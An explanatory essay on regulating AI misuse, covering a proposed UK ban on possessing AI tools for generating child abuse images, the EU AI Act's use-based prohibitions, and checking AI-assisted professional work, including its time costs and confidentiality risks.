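A ban on possessing a dangerous tool lets police act before anyone has used it. The UK government proposed such a ban in 2025 for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had the tool, but not when or how they used it.

The EU has chosen to prohibit certain sales and uses instead. Deployers break the AI Act's new ban if they use any AI system to generate the forbidden material, even a lawful system whose safeguards they bypassed. But the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons as deployers, so they fall mostly under national criminal law, where the images themselves may be enough evidence.

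To enforce a law against possessing an AI tool, police have to find the tool. They might find it through a tip, an arrest for something else or an investigation of the site that distributed it, but a model file on a private computer attracts no attention. Possession offences also work only for specialised tools. A general model that can help a criminal with a poison can also help a student with chemistry, so banning possession of it would criminalise a great many harmless people. Even a narrow offence needs exceptions for people who test safeguards or investigate crimes, as the European Union recognises in its rules on abuse material.

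### Checks on the finished work

In regulated professions, the most practical measure may be to check the work, whoever or whatever produced it. A court can look up every decision a brief cites. An engineering firm can have a second engineer repeat the critical calculations, and a software company can test new code before using it. These checks also catch human mistakes, and they give employees no reason to switch to a private phone.

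Checks also take time. Suppose a report takes four hours to write by hand and one hour with a chatbot. With a one-hour check, the employer still saves two hours, but a proper check of a complex report could take three hours, which would cancel the saving. Managers may then be tempted to shorten the check, or reviewers may hand it to another chatbot. An AI reviewer can be useful, but it may miss the same errors if it resembles the model that wrote the report.

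Some kinds of work are also much easier to check than others. A reviewer can confirm that a cited case exists, but may not notice that a summary left out the one important inspection report unless they read all the originals. Even a thorough check comes too late to protect the data. If an employee pasted a confidential report into a private chatbot account, the provider still has the text even if the summary is perfect.
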